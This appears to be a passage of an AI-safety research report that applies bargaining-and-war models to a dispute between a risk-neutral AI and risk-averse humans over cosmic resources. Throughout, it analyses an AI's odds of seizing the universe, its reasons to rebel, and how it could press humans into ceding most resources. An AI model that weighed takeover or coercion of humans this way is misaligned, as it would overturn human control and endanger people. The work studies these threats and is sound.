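# Bargaining and war between risk-neutral AI agents and risk-averse humans over cosmic resources

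## The prize, the two parties and what risk attitude means

An advanced AI and humanity might one day want different things done with the same galaxies. AI safety researchers have begun to study whether the two could divide them by agreement or would fight, using tools that economists and political scientists built for studying bargaining and war. For example, suppose an AI has a 50% chance of seizing the whole reachable universe if it tries, and gets nothing if it fails. Humans offer it a guaranteed 40% and would keep the other 60%. Should the AI accept?

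If the AI values each extra galaxy as much as the last and fighting destroys nothing, it should refuse an offer of 40% of the universe, because an even chance of winning everything is worth half the universe to it. Most people, by contrast, would readily take 60% of the universe for certain over a coin toss between all of it and none.

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, analyze the AI's side of this case. Their AI wants as many paperclips as possible and puts its chance of a successful takeover at 50%, so humans would have to offer it more than half the universe's resources to dissuade it from trying. They think such an offer is unworkable because more than half of everything would become paperclips, an AI with that much might soon be able to take the rest, and it might not believe the offer.

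### How large the prize is

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could still reach and use. It is finite because the expansion of space is speeding up, which prevents anything that leaves Earth now, even light, from ever reaching places beyond a certain distance. Cosmologists call that boundary the event horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts it 16.5 billion light years away and estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie inside it, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Those galaxies are less than 5% of the ones now observable from Earth.

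The boundary is standard cosmology. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places it at a redshift of about 1.8, as does Ord. Redshift is the stretching of light from distant galaxies, and it serves as a measure of distance. *A Map of the Universe* had earlier calculated a slightly closer boundary, at 1.69, with about 2 × 10²¹ stars inside.

It is far less certain how much of this matter anyone could use. Reachable volume grows with the cube of travel speed, so a civilisation limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or a very thin plasma between the galaxies. These uncertainties matter less for a dispute over shares, since they shrink the whole prize without changing the fractions. A bigger worry is Ord's assumption that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's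 accelerating expansion, stays constant or nearly so. If it weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, there would be no fixed limit on the number of reachable galaxies.

Waiting costs galaxies. About three slip out of reach every year, which is roughly one part in 5 billion of the total. Ord's figures for longer delays are these:

| Delay before setting out | Reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
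| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 or so in our own Local Group |

In absolute terms, the losses from delay sound enormous. In *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated that each second of delay in colonising our local supercluster forgoes about 10²⁹ potential human lives if computers could run human minds, and over 10 trillion if only biological humans count. But he argued that for someone who wants to maximise the expected number of good lives, cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential) by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord made a similar point in *The Precipice* (2020), arguing that the relative loss is what matters and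 that it accumulates slowly.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI that values galaxies linearly and doesn't care when it gets them. Negotiating for a thousand years would shrink the prize by about one part in 5 million, so the AI should accept the delay if doing so improved its expected share by even a hundredth of a percent. Stars would burn fuel in the meantime, but Ord calculates that they radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as starlight, a trivial loss for a civilisation that could use the rest. If an AI is in a hurry, rivals or odds of victory that worsen with time would explain it better than cosmic expansion.

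### Who is bargaining

"The AI" and "humanity" are simplifications. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, allows the AI side to be one superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones, or a union of different systems under some agreement, as long as it can coordinate well enough to fight. The more important assumption is that neither side is sure to win. Goldstein considers only AIs with roughly human-level power, because strategic models don't apply when one side is as dominant as a person stepping on an anthill. This report assumes only that the AI's chance of winning, *p*, is not too close to 0 or 1.

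### Expected utility and attitudes to risk

An agent's expected utility from a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent wins with probability *p*, its expected utility is *p* × *u*(winning) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(losing). An expected-utility maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility. The function *u* summarises how the agent chooses between gambles, and it need not measure pleasure or effort. Thornley and MacAskill point out that an AI might work equally hard for its tenth dollar and its thousandth, even if the thousandth adds less utility.

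Suppose an agent can choose between $40 for certain and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. The toss has an expected value of $50. An agent that is risk-neutral in money takes the toss, because its utility is linear in dollars and it therefore values a gamble at its expected value. An agent that is risk-averse in money prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected value, and if it is averse enough, it will accept a smaller sure sum too. One utility function that Thornley and MacAskill use is *u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), where *w* is wealth in dollars. For an agent with this function and no initial wealth, $40 has a utility of 0.330 and the toss has an expected utility of 0.316, so the agent takes the $40.

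A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that an agent values exactly as much as the gamble. Here it is about $38 for the risk-averse agent and $50 for the risk-neutral one.

A risk-averse agent will still take some gambles. In an example from *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a study of how to instil such preferences in AI systems, an agent with the same utility function passes up a sure $5 for a 75% chance of $600.

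For shares of the universe a simpler function will do. Let *y* be the share that humans hold, from 0 to 1, and let their utility be *u*(*y*) = *y*^γ, with the exponent γ above 0 and no greater than 1. At γ = 1 they are risk-neutral, and the lower γ is, the more risk-averse they are. A gamble that yields everything with probability *P* and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of exactly *P*, so its certainty equivalent is the share *y* for which *y*^γ = *P*, or *P*^(1/γ). An even chance of the whole universe is therefore worth:

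- 50% for certain if γ = 1
- 25% if γ = 1/2
- just over 6% if γ = 1/4

These exponents are illustrative. With γ = 1/2, the humans in the opening case would prefer any guaranteed share above a quarter to the coin toss. They proposed to keep 60%, so they could offer much more and still prefer the deal to the coin toss.

Values are satiable if a small amount of resources fully or nearly satisfies them. Satiable values are the extreme case of risk aversion. The exponential function above is an example, because its utility never exceeds 1 and the agent gets most of that from its first few hundred dollars. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that an AI with this function would choose a 51% chance of about $394 over a 50% chance of the entire universe.

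How risk-averse an agent looks also depends on the stakes. If we replace 0.01 in that function with 0.000001, the AI is almost exactly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001. Anyone who watched it make thousand-dollar choices would call it risk-neutral. Yet it would give up a 50% chance of the universe for a 51% chance of about $3.94 million.

### Averse to risk in what?

A risk attitude is an attitude to gambles over a particular quantity. Thornley and MacAskill's paperclip maximiser is risk-neutral in resources only because they assume, for simplicity, that each extra unit of resources yields the same number of extra paperclips. If each extra unit yielded fewer paperclips than the last, an AI could be risk-neutral in paperclips but risk-averse in resources.

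Ord's discussion of computing in the far future provides a less artificial example. An AI that wants as much total computation as possible, wherever it happens, is risk-neutral in galaxies, because each galaxy can compute separately and twice as many galaxies can do about twice as much. If the AI instead wants the largest possible *single* computation, with all the results in one place, results from distant galaxies would have to be sent back before expansion cuts them off in about 150 billion years, while the universe is still relatively warm and computing takes more energy. On Ord's rough figures, one galaxy that waited until 500 billion years from now could do about as much as a billion of these distant galaxies, if no other physical limit prevented it. (He notes that others have questioned whether waiting for the universe to cool helps this much.) An AI with this goal could be risk-neutral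 in computation and still have little use for more than one good cluster. The nearby Virgo cluster has around 1,000 galaxies, about one part in 20 million of the endowment.

The distinction also matters for AI design. Thornley and MacAskill consider making an AI risk-averse in "points", a score its developers control, but advise against relying on this approach. The AI might be risk-averse about points but risk-neutral about paperclips, and would then still have a reason to rebel to get more paperclips. Since the parties here are dividing galaxies, the relevant risk attitudes are those towards galaxies.

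### Diminishing utility and risk weighting

Throughout this report, risk aversion comes from diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra unit of resources adds less utility than the one before. This is how economists usually use the term. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent can also dislike gambles while valuing every galaxy equally, because it gives better outcomes less weight than their probabilities would suggest.

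The two kinds of risk aversion can be hard to tell apart. Suppose an agent has linear utility but squares the probability of the better outcome before weighing it. It then values an even chance of the whole universe as much as a certain 25%, as do the humans with γ = 1/2, and the two agree on every other all-or-nothing gamble. They disagree once part of the prize is safe. Suppose each has a secure 36% of the universe and an even chance of rising to 100%, for an average of 68%. The humans value this gamble at 64%, close to the average, because they already have the part of the prize they care about most. The risk-weighting agent values it at only 52%.

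Some agents with diminishing utility become less cautious about a given gamble as they get richer, but an agent with an exponential utility function stays equally cautious. This is one reason Thornley and MacAskill recommend that function. The deeper difference between diminishing utility and risk weighting is that agents with diminishing utility satisfy all the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and risk-weighting agents generally don't. So an AI that values galaxies linearly is sure to be risk-neutral in galaxies only if it maximises expected utility.

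### Four premises

The simple version of the dispute, with a linear AI on one side and cautious humans on the other, rests on four premises:

1. The AI's utility rises in a straight line with its share of the endowment. An AI that wanted only the largest single computation would break this premise.
2. Humans are risk-averse in resources. Bostrom observes that an individual's marginal utility from material wealth falls quickly once basic needs are met, but he also doubts that this must hold for resources that could buy vastly longer lives and greater mental powers. And a utilitarian who adds up lives may value galaxies as linearly as any paperclip maximiser.
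3. Both sides agree on the AI's chance of winning. If each is optimistic about its own prospects, each may demand more than the other will give.
4. Both sides can make deals that stick. A guaranteed 40% is worth 40% only if the AI is certain of getting it and keeping it.

The last two come from the bargaining model of war, in which each side compares a negotiated split with a costly gamble. Goldstein stresses that the model predicts peace only when the parties agree on the odds and can credibly commit to a bargain, and he thinks there is a significant risk that AIs and humans will do neither.

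## Which divisions both sides would prefer to war

War destroys things that the winner would have liked to keep. If two enemies could foresee how a war would end, they could agree to that outcome without fighting and both be better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon treats this waste as the central puzzle about war and asks what stops leaders who know that fighting is wasteful from finding a deal that both sides prefer.

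An AI with a 50% chance of winning the universe would gain enormously from a war on average, but it would gain more from a deal that gave it 60% of it. So the fact that one side expects to gain from war doesn't explain why it fights. Fearon argues that to explain a war between rational opponents, we have to explain why they couldn't reach a deal that both preferred to fighting. He uses a simple model to show that, under broad conditions, at least one such deal always exists.

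### War as a costly lottery

In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, divide something like territory. The model works the same way if A is an AI, B is humanity and the territory is the reachable universe.

1. The whole prize has size 1. The AI's share is *x* and humans get the rest, 1 − *x*. Each side's utility is 0 if it gets nothing and 1 if it gets everything.
2. If they fight, the AI wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes the whole prize. Each side also pays a cost whether it wins or loses. These costs, *c*_A for the AI and *c*_B for humans, are in units of utility. War is therefore a costly lottery.
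3. The AI's expected utility from war is *p* − *c*_A, and humanity's is 1 − *p* − *c*_B. These two payoffs are the disagreement point, meaning what each side gets if bargaining fails.
4. Suppose both sides are risk-neutral, so that the utility of a share equals the share. The AI will then accept any share above *p* − *c*_A, which is its reservation share. Humans need more than 1 − *p* − *c*_B for themselves, so they will let the AI have anything up to *p* + *c*_B.
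5. Both sides therefore prefer peace to war whenever the AI's share lies between *p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B. This is the bargaining range, and its width is the two sides' combined cost of fighting.

Fearon illustrates this with two players dividing $100. Either player can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking the whole $100. War is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so neither will settle for less than $30. Any split that gives each player more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

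The result also holds if the players are risk-averse. Suppose they divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning, so that the AI gets a share *p* and humans get 1 − *p*. A risk-neutral or risk-averse party likes a guaranteed share at least as much as a gamble with the same average. Each side therefore likes this split at least as much as a costless war, and strictly prefers it to a costly one. Both sides also prefer splits that give the AI slightly more or slightly less than *p* to a costly war, and Fearon's formal proof uses these splits.

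The costs in this model are relative to what is at stake. Fearon points out that if two states have little to gain from beating each other, *c*_A and *c*_B are large even when a war would do little damage. The reverse is more worrying here, because a war over the whole reachable universe could do terrible damage and still have a small *c*_A.

The model needs three assumptions:

- There is a true probability that the AI would win, and the two sides agree on it.
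- Neither side is risk-seeking, which would mean preferring a gamble to a certain share with the same average.
- The two sides can divide the prize as finely as they like.

The model also assumes that both sides would keep any deal they made. Fearon treats the inability to make binding promises as a separate cause of war.

### When war destroys part of the prize

Goldstein applies a slightly different version of the model to AI and humanity, in which war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize and the winner takes the rest. This replaces subtracting an amount from each side's payoff for fighting. If the AI has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the resources, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the original prize to the AI. If the AI's chance is 30% and the destruction is the same, humans have a 70% chance of winning, so war is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the original prize to them.

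The reservation share, the least a side would accept instead of war, is *p*(1 − *d*) for a risk-neutral AI and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) for risk-neutral humans. The AI's share in a deal can therefore be anything from *p*(1 − *d*) to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which leaves humans with exactly their reservation share. Goldstein's text mistakenly gives the upper end as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is the humans' own reservation share.

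Subtracting the lower end of the range from the upper end cancels *p* and leaves a width of *d*, the share that war would destroy. Saving this share is the only gain from peace that two risk-neutral parties can divide. Fearon's $100 example also fits this version of the model. Fighting would use up $40 of the $100, so *d* is 0.4, each player's reservation share is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, and the range is 40 percentage points wide.

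Even a very weak party should therefore prefer a deal. Suppose the AI has a 95% chance of winning and war would destroy a tenth of the prize. The AI would demand at least 85.5%. Humans who conceded that much would keep 14.5%, whereas fighting would give them 4.5% on average. Robert Powell derives this result for states in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). If both states know everything relevant and fighting destroys resources, a state always does better by conceding enough to satisfy its opponent than by fighting, however large the concession.

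Powell doubts that this fits history. Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more confident about what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to concede that much. He concludes that models of this kind leave out something important, which he thinks is often the inability to make lasting promises.

### Adding human risk aversion

So far both sides have been risk-neutral. Now let human utility be *u*(*y*) = *y*^γ, as before. If they fight, they win with probability 1 − *p* and get what remains of the prize, 1 − *d*. Their expected utility from war is:

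(1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*)^γ

Their reservation share is the certain share with the same utility, so we set *y*^γ equal to this expression and raise both sides to the power 1/γ:

*y* = (1 − *p*)^(1/γ) × (1 − *d*)

The AI can therefore get at most 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/γ)(1 − *d*). Suppose the AI has an even chance of winning. The table shows the shares for the AI that both sides prefer to war, first if war destroys a tenth of the prize and then if it destroys nothing.

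| Human exponent γ | Least humans would accept (*d* = 0.1) | AI's share in a deal (*d* = 0.1) | AI's share in a deal (*d* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 45% | 45% to 55% | 50% exactly |
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 45% to 77.5% | 50% to 75% |
| 0.1 | about 0.09% | 45% to 99.9% | 50% to 99.9% |

Risk aversion makes the range much wider, but only in one direction. The lower end depends on the AI's odds and the destructiveness of war, and human preferences don't appear in it. However cautious humans are, the AI won't accept a smaller share because of it. Human caution only creates more deals in which the AI does well. (Which deal the two would choose from this range is a separate problem.)

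The last column, where war destroys nothing, matters most. If both sides are risk-neutral, the range of divisions they would both accept shrinks to a single one, which leaves each side indifferent between fighting and settling. The range is still wide when the humans are risk-averse.

Fearon says that deals still exist when war has no costs "provided both are risk-averse". This condition is sufficient, but one strictly risk-averse side is enough, as long as neither side is certain to win. Suppose war has no costs, the AI is risk-neutral and only humans are strictly risk-averse. The AI is indifferent between war and a split in proportion to the odds, since both give it *p* on average. Humans strictly prefer the split, since it gives them for certain what war gives them only on average. They could therefore give the AI slightly more than *p* and still prefer the deal to war, and the AI would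 then prefer it too.

At zero cost, the width of the range is the gap between what humans would win on average and the smaller certain share that they would accept instead. With γ = 0.5, this gap is largest when the odds are even:

- If the AI has a 10% chance of winning, its share can be 10% to 19%.
- If it has a 50% chance, its share can be 50% to 75%.
- If it has a 90% chance, its share can be 90% to 99%.

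The range of divisions that both sides prefer to war is narrow when the outcome of a war is nearly certain, because humans would then give up little to avoid the risk. An AI that was almost sure to win would gain little from a deal if fighting would use up or destroy few resources.

### How much of the universe would a war destroy?

The case where war destroys none of the prize would have little relevance to a dispute between states, since every real war destroys a good part of what the states are fighting over. It is much more relevant when the prize is the cosmic endowment. A war that ruined every planet in the Solar System would be by far the worst event in human history, but it would destroy at most one star system out of the 10²¹ or more stars within reach.

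If both parties valued galaxies linearly, the width of the bargaining range would be *d*, which in this case is about one star. All the deals that both preferred to war would be nearly identical, and neither party would gain much from them compared with war. Even a tiny disagreement about who would win could leave no deal that both preferred to war.

A war might waste more time than matter, but on Ord's figures, even a war that delayed all expansion by a million years would reduce the endowment by only about 0.02%. A short war over the Solar System therefore seems to waste almost nothing that matters to an AI that cares only about the number of galaxies it ends up with.

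The usual reason for expecting a deal, that war is destructive, is weak for a linear AI in this setting. The range of deals that both sides prefer to war comes mostly from human risk aversion. With γ = 0.5 and even odds, humans would accept any deal that gave the AI less than 75%, even if *d* were zero. If humans also valued galaxies linearly, the range would almost disappear.

There are two reasons to think that a local war would do more harm than this. The first is that humans would lose things that a count of galaxies leaves out, including the lives of those killed. Fearon's version accounts for this better than Goldstein's because it includes a separate loss of utility from war for each side. Suppose that γ is 0.5, the odds are even, no galaxies are lost, and the suffering caused by war lowers humans' utility by 0.1. Their expected utility from war falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the certain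 share with that utility is 0.4² = 16%. They would now let the AI have up to 84% rather than 75%. The AI could therefore gain more from a deal, but war would be no less attractive to it.

The other reason is that a war might leave nobody able to expand beyond Earth. If there were a 10% chance of this and each side were otherwise equally likely to win, the AI would have a 45% chance of getting everything. For a linear AI, that is as bad as an evenly matched war certain to destroy a tenth of the endowment. Damage on Earth would be negligible in cosmic terms, so what a linear AI expects to lose from a local war depends far more on the risk of mutual ruin than on how much the war destroys.

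### The case for a ruinous war

A war that spread beyond the Solar System could be far more destructive. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) considers a war between two civilisations that each control a galaxy and have developed every useful technology. He concludes that it would last millions and perhaps billions of years, be ruinous for both sides and permanently reduce how much either could grow.

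Millidge's main reason is that distance favours the defender. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so an attacker there would see targets in our galaxy as they were 2.5 million years ago, and nothing it sent could arrive for at least another 2.5 million years. A defender that kept its people and machines spread out and moving would be very hard to hit. It could also use much less energy to deflect incoming objects than the attacker had spent on launching them. Millidge expects the attacker to use up more resources than it could gain by settling what was left of the defender's galaxy. He says he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong about the details.

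If Millidge is right, the AI's expected payoff from war in Fearon's model, *p* − *c*_A, is negative. The AI would rather leave the other side's galaxies alone than attack, even if it got nothing in return. Goldstein's version can't represent this, because the losing side gives up only its claim to the prize, so *p*(1 − *d*) is never below zero. That assumption makes sense for a fight over unclaimed galaxies, but not for an attacker that has to use up galaxies it already owns.

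The losses from war would then deter it even between two parties with linear utility. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who reviewed Millidge's analysis, concludes that a paperclip maximiser would end up with more paperclips by using and defending its own galaxy than by invading its neighbours.

However, Millidge's argument is about two mature and evenly matched civilisations, and the dispute between humans and an AI would probably begin long before either side had matured. Humans all live on one planet, whose position anyone can predict far in advance. Millidge makes an exception for this kind of case, since a first strike could destroy a young civilisation with few resources. He also thinks hatred or ideology might drive an attacker to fight even when it would lose more than it gained.

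The prospect of heavy losses in a late war could make an early one more tempting. Wiblin expects that whoever settles a galaxy first will keep it, and that a settlement phase of a few million years will therefore decide almost all ownership. If shares are that hard to change later, a party that wants more has a strong reason to get it at the start, when fighting would bring only small losses. The case for peace also depends most on human risk aversion at this early stage.

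The two kinds of war are connected, because neither side could be sure that an early war would stay small. If there were a 10% chance that it would spread between the stars and destroy half of the endowment, the expected loss would be 5% of the endowment. For two linear parties, the range of divisions that both prefer to war would then be about 5 percentage points wide instead of one star wide. I know of no good estimate of the chance of escalation, so it seems wrong to treat *d* as exactly zero, but it's also hard to argue that it must be large.

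### Prizes that won't divide, and gamblers

Some disputes seem to allow only two outcomes. One of Fearon's examples is the quarrel over who should take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. If no available outcome falls inside the bargaining range, two rational parties may fight even though both would have preferred some compromise to war.

Fearon doubts that indivisible issues explain many wars. Most disputes involve several issues, so one side can concede one in return for something else. States can also pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. If an issue has only two possible outcomes, the parties can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts and avoid wars.

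The cosmic endowment should be easier to divide than most things that states fight over. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, so the parties could adjust a deal one galaxy at a time, and they could split galaxies if they needed smaller steps. If humans preferred nearby galaxies and the AI didn't care about distance, humans could give up two distant galaxies for each nearby one and both sides would gain. Control of the Solar System may be harder to share, but humans could keep it and give the AI galaxies elsewhere in exchange.

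Powell argues that indivisibility never removes the bargaining range. Suppose the prize must go entirely to one side, and war would give it to the AI with probability *p* but destroy a fraction *d* of it. A lottery with the same odds would destroy nothing, so the AI's expected share would be *p* instead of *p*(1 − *d*), and humans would gain too. He compares this to settling a lawsuit by binding arbitration, which helps only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. He thinks the real obstacle is that the loser of the lottery may refuse to hand over the prize.

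A lottery works less well for the universe than for territory. It saves only what war would have destroyed, so if *d* is close to zero, a linear AI is almost indifferent between a lottery and war. A lottery would spare humans the deaths and suffering of war, but unlike a division of the galaxies, it would still leave them with the all-or-nothing gamble they most want to avoid.

Risk-seeking parties are a more serious problem for the result. Fearon compares a risk-seeking leader to a "compulsive gambler" who keeps betting until he can expect to lose his state and his regime. He thinks few leaders have been like this, though Hitler may have been, because leaders normally want to keep their territory and power. This is some evidence about people who run states, but little evidence about a newly built AI. An AI would be risk-seeking in resources if it needed nearly all of the endowment to achieve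 its goal and had little use for half of it.

Two slightly risk-seeking sides can still both prefer some divisions to war. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a mathematical lecture based on Fearon's model, gives one nation a 40% chance of winning and each nation a war cost of 0.2 units of utility. It uses power functions like the one for humans above, but allows exponents greater than 1, which make a nation risk-seeking. If both nations have an exponent of 1, they both prefer a deal to war when the first nation's share is between 20% and 60%. With exponents of 1.5, this range narrows to about 34% to 46%, and with exponents of 2, there is no deal that both prefer to war.

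Human risk aversion can make up for some risk-seeking by the AI. Suppose war costs nothing, each side has an even chance of winning everything, and the AI's utility is *x*². The AI would then require about 71% of the resources to avoid war. Risk-neutral humans would require 50%, so no deal would be possible. Humans with γ = 0.5 would accept 25%, so both sides would prefer a deal that gave the AI between 71% and 75%. But if the AI's chance of winning were 30%, it would still require about 55%, and the same humans would require 49%. These shares total more than 100%, so the two sides would fight unless they could agree on a lottery.

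## How risk aversion changes who gets the larger share

In the earlier example with even odds, γ = 0.5 and a tenth of the prize lost in a war, both sides prefer a deal to fighting if it gives humans between 22.5% and 55% of the universe. Either side could therefore get the larger share, since the AI's share ranges from 77.5% down to 45%.

Rationality alone doesn't narrow the range of possible splits. In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Rasmusen (2020) considers two players who simultaneously demand shares of a pie and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. Splits of 50–50, 70–30, 80–20 and infinitely many others are all equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own demand.

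Economists usually use one of two theories to choose among these splits. John Nash's 1950 theory derives a split from conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, and Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 theory models the offers and counteroffers. The more risk-averse side usually gets less under either theory.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Lippman and McCardle (2012), in *Embedded Nash Bargaining*, set out Nash's four conditions. In plain terms:

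- No other possible deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off.
- Swapping the labels of the two sides swaps their payoffs and changes nothing else.
- Changing the scale on which we measure either side's utility doesn't change the deal.
- If some deals become unavailable but the chosen one doesn't, the two sides still choose it.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. Under this rule, each side's gain is its utility from a deal minus its utility at the disagreement point, and the solution is the deal with the largest product of the two gains.

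Suppose first that both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. The AI's gain is then its share, 1 − *y*, and humanity's gain is *y*^γ, so the solution is the *y* that maximises:

(1 − *y*) × *y*^γ

At the maximum, a tiny increase in the human share raises the second factor by the same proportion as it lowers the first. These proportional changes are γ/*y* and 1/(1 − *y*) per unit of *y*. Setting them equal gives:

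*y* = γ/(1 + γ)

Two parties with linear utility therefore split the universe equally. Humans get a third if γ = 0.5, a fifth if γ = 0.25 and about 9% if γ = 0.1.

The same thing happens with other utility functions. If a more risk-averse bargainer takes over one side, the other side gets more. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) traces this general result to work by Alvin Roth in 1979 and by Richard Kihlstrom, Roth and David Schmeidler in 1981.

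Suppose the two sides are about to settle on half each when the AI demands one percentage point more. The AI would accept a risk of up to 2% of ending up with nothing to get 51% instead of 50%. Humans with γ = 0.5 would accept a risk of only about 1% to keep 50% instead of 49%. The AI can therefore be more stubborn. The two limits are about equal, at 1.5%, once the human share has fallen to a third. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) describes a similar definition of Nash's solution. Under this definition, if one side would run some risk of breakdown to get a different deal, the other side would run the same risk to keep the Nash deal.

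### When the alternative is war

If failed talks lead to war, the disagreement point is no longer zero for either side. War has an expected utility of 0.45 for the AI in the running example, and 0.5 × √0.9, or about 0.474, for humans with γ = 0.5. The solution is now the *y* that maximises:

(0.55 − *y*) × (√*y* − 0.474)

In this case, risk-averse humans get about 38% and the AI gets about 62%, even though each side is equally likely to win a war. Risk-neutral humans would get 50%, so risk aversion lowers their share by about 12 percentage points.

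In *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, Li, Sun and colleagues separate two causes of the loss. First, cautious humans value war less, which lowers their reservation share. This widens the bargaining range, and the AI gets part of the increase. Second, cautious humans bargain less hard within any given range, because each further galaxy adds less utility and they have more to lose from a breakdown.

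We can measure the effect of the lower reservation share by asking what humans would get if the two sides simply split the range down the middle. Any further loss comes from weaker bargaining within the range. These figures are illustrations for even odds and *d* = 0.1:

| Human exponent γ | Least humans would accept | Human share at the middle of the range | Human share in the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
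| 1 (risk-neutral) | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 38.8% | 37.8% |
| 0.25 | 5.6% | 30.3% | 24.6% |
| 0.1 | about 0.09% | 27.5% | 11.3% |

Moderately cautious humans lose nearly all of this share because their reservation share is lower, but extremely cautious humans lose another 16 points because they bargain weakly within the bargaining range.

Lippman and McCardle prove that the direction of the effect doesn't depend on these particular functions. If disagreement leads to a gamble and every possible deal has a certain outcome, a bargainer who becomes more risk-averse never gets a larger share.

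Cautious humans get a smaller share than humans with linear utility would in the same negotiation, but they gain more from avoiding war. Humans with γ = 0.5 value a war as much as a certain 22.5% of the resources, so a deal that gives them 37.8% is a gain of about 15 percentage points. Humans with linear utility gain only 5 points from their deal.

Nash's second condition also implies that the two sides are equally good at bargaining, but the AI may be better. Lippman and McCardle mention a version that drops this condition and gives the sides different weights. If the AI had twice the weight, so that we squared its gain before multiplying it by the humans' gain, the human share in the example would fall from 38% to 33%.

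### Who makes the last offer

The rules of the negotiation can affect the split more than any factor discussed so far. Suppose one side makes a single final offer, and war follows if the other side rejects it. If the AI makes the offer, it will give humans barely more than their reservation share of 22.5% and keep about 77.5%. If humans make the offer, they will leave the AI with its reservation share, *p*(1 − *d*), or 45%, and keep about 55%.

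If humans' utility were linear in resources, the right to make the final offer would move only 10% of the universe between the two sides. With γ = 0.5 it moves 32.5%, and with γ = 0.1 it moves almost 55%, because an AI making the final offer would then leave humans less than a thousandth of the universe.

The right to make the offers is worth much more to the bolder side. Lippman and McCardle give the example of two people in a lawsuit over $1 million. One of them is far more risk-averse and would get $405,000 on average if the case went to a verdict. If the bolder person makes all the offers, the cautious one settles for about $112,000, which leaves the bolder person with $293,000 more than his average award in court. If the cautious person makes them, she gets about $429,000, only $24,000 more than her average award. Applying Nash's solution at each stage of the case gives her about $200,000.

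A wider range of deals that both sides prefer to war makes it more likely that one of them is available, but it also gives each side more to gain by holding out. Rasmusen models how holding out can make talks between rational players collapse. Each player chooses how tough to be, and being tougher brings a larger share but raises the chance that the talks collapse and both get nothing. In the simplest version, the players split equally when they agree, but the talks collapse half the time, even though both understand the game perfectly. The collapse rate falls to about 17% in a version where the danger grows more steeply with toughness, and other versions can make it as small as we like. If one player is more risk-averse, that player gets a smaller share.

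In an experiment by Babcock (1995), uncertainty made bargaining less efficient, and the effect of a wider range of deals that both sides would accept depended on whether there was uncertainty. So we can't assume that human caution makes peace more likely just because it widens this range.

### Patience and the risk of breakdown

In Rubinstein's model, the two sides take turns making offers. A side that rejects an offer must wait a round before making its own, and both sides lose something by waiting. In the only equilibrium, the first proposer offers exactly enough to make the other side indifferent between accepting and waiting, and the other side accepts at once.

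If both sides have linear utilities and a payoff loses a tenth of its value with each round of delay, the first proposer gets about 53%. The split approaches 50–50 as the rounds get shorter. If one side is more impatient, it gets less. With linear utilities and very short rounds, a side that discounts the future twice as fast as the other gets a third.

A linear AI that doesn't care when it gets its galaxies loses only about one part in 5 billion of the prize for each year of talks. If humans discounted the future by just 1% a year, they would be 50 million times as impatient. The AI would then get practically everything if humans couldn't go to war. Because they can, humans would get about 22.5%, the same share as if the AI could make a final offer.

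This prediction is fragile because it depends on the ratio of two small numbers. If humans, like the AI, cared about delay only because it loses galaxies, the two sides would be equally patient and the split would be close to 50–50, whatever the value of γ. Attitudes to risk wouldn't matter because waiting would shrink the prize by a known amount, so neither side would face a gamble.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compare two reasons for settling, impatience and the risk that the talks will break down. As either reason becomes very weak, the outcome approaches a Nash solution. But the utilities in that solution describe attitudes to time if the reason is impatience, and attitudes to gambles if it is the risk of breakdown.

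For the cosmic endowment, the risk of breakdown seems much more important than delay. Suppose the talks had a one-in-a-million chance each year of collapsing into war. An AI expecting to get 62% from a deal would lose, in expectation, over a thousand times as much from this risk as from the delay itself. So even a very patient AI would have a reason to settle.

The outcome is then close to the earlier Nash solution. For example, if each rejected offer brings a 10% chance of war, humans with γ = 0.5 get 36.9% when the AI makes the first offer and 38.7% when they make it. As the chance of war gets smaller, both figures approach 37.8%. But if the AI were sure that talks would never collapse by accident, it could wait for humans to give in.

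### Which kinds of caution weaken a bargainer

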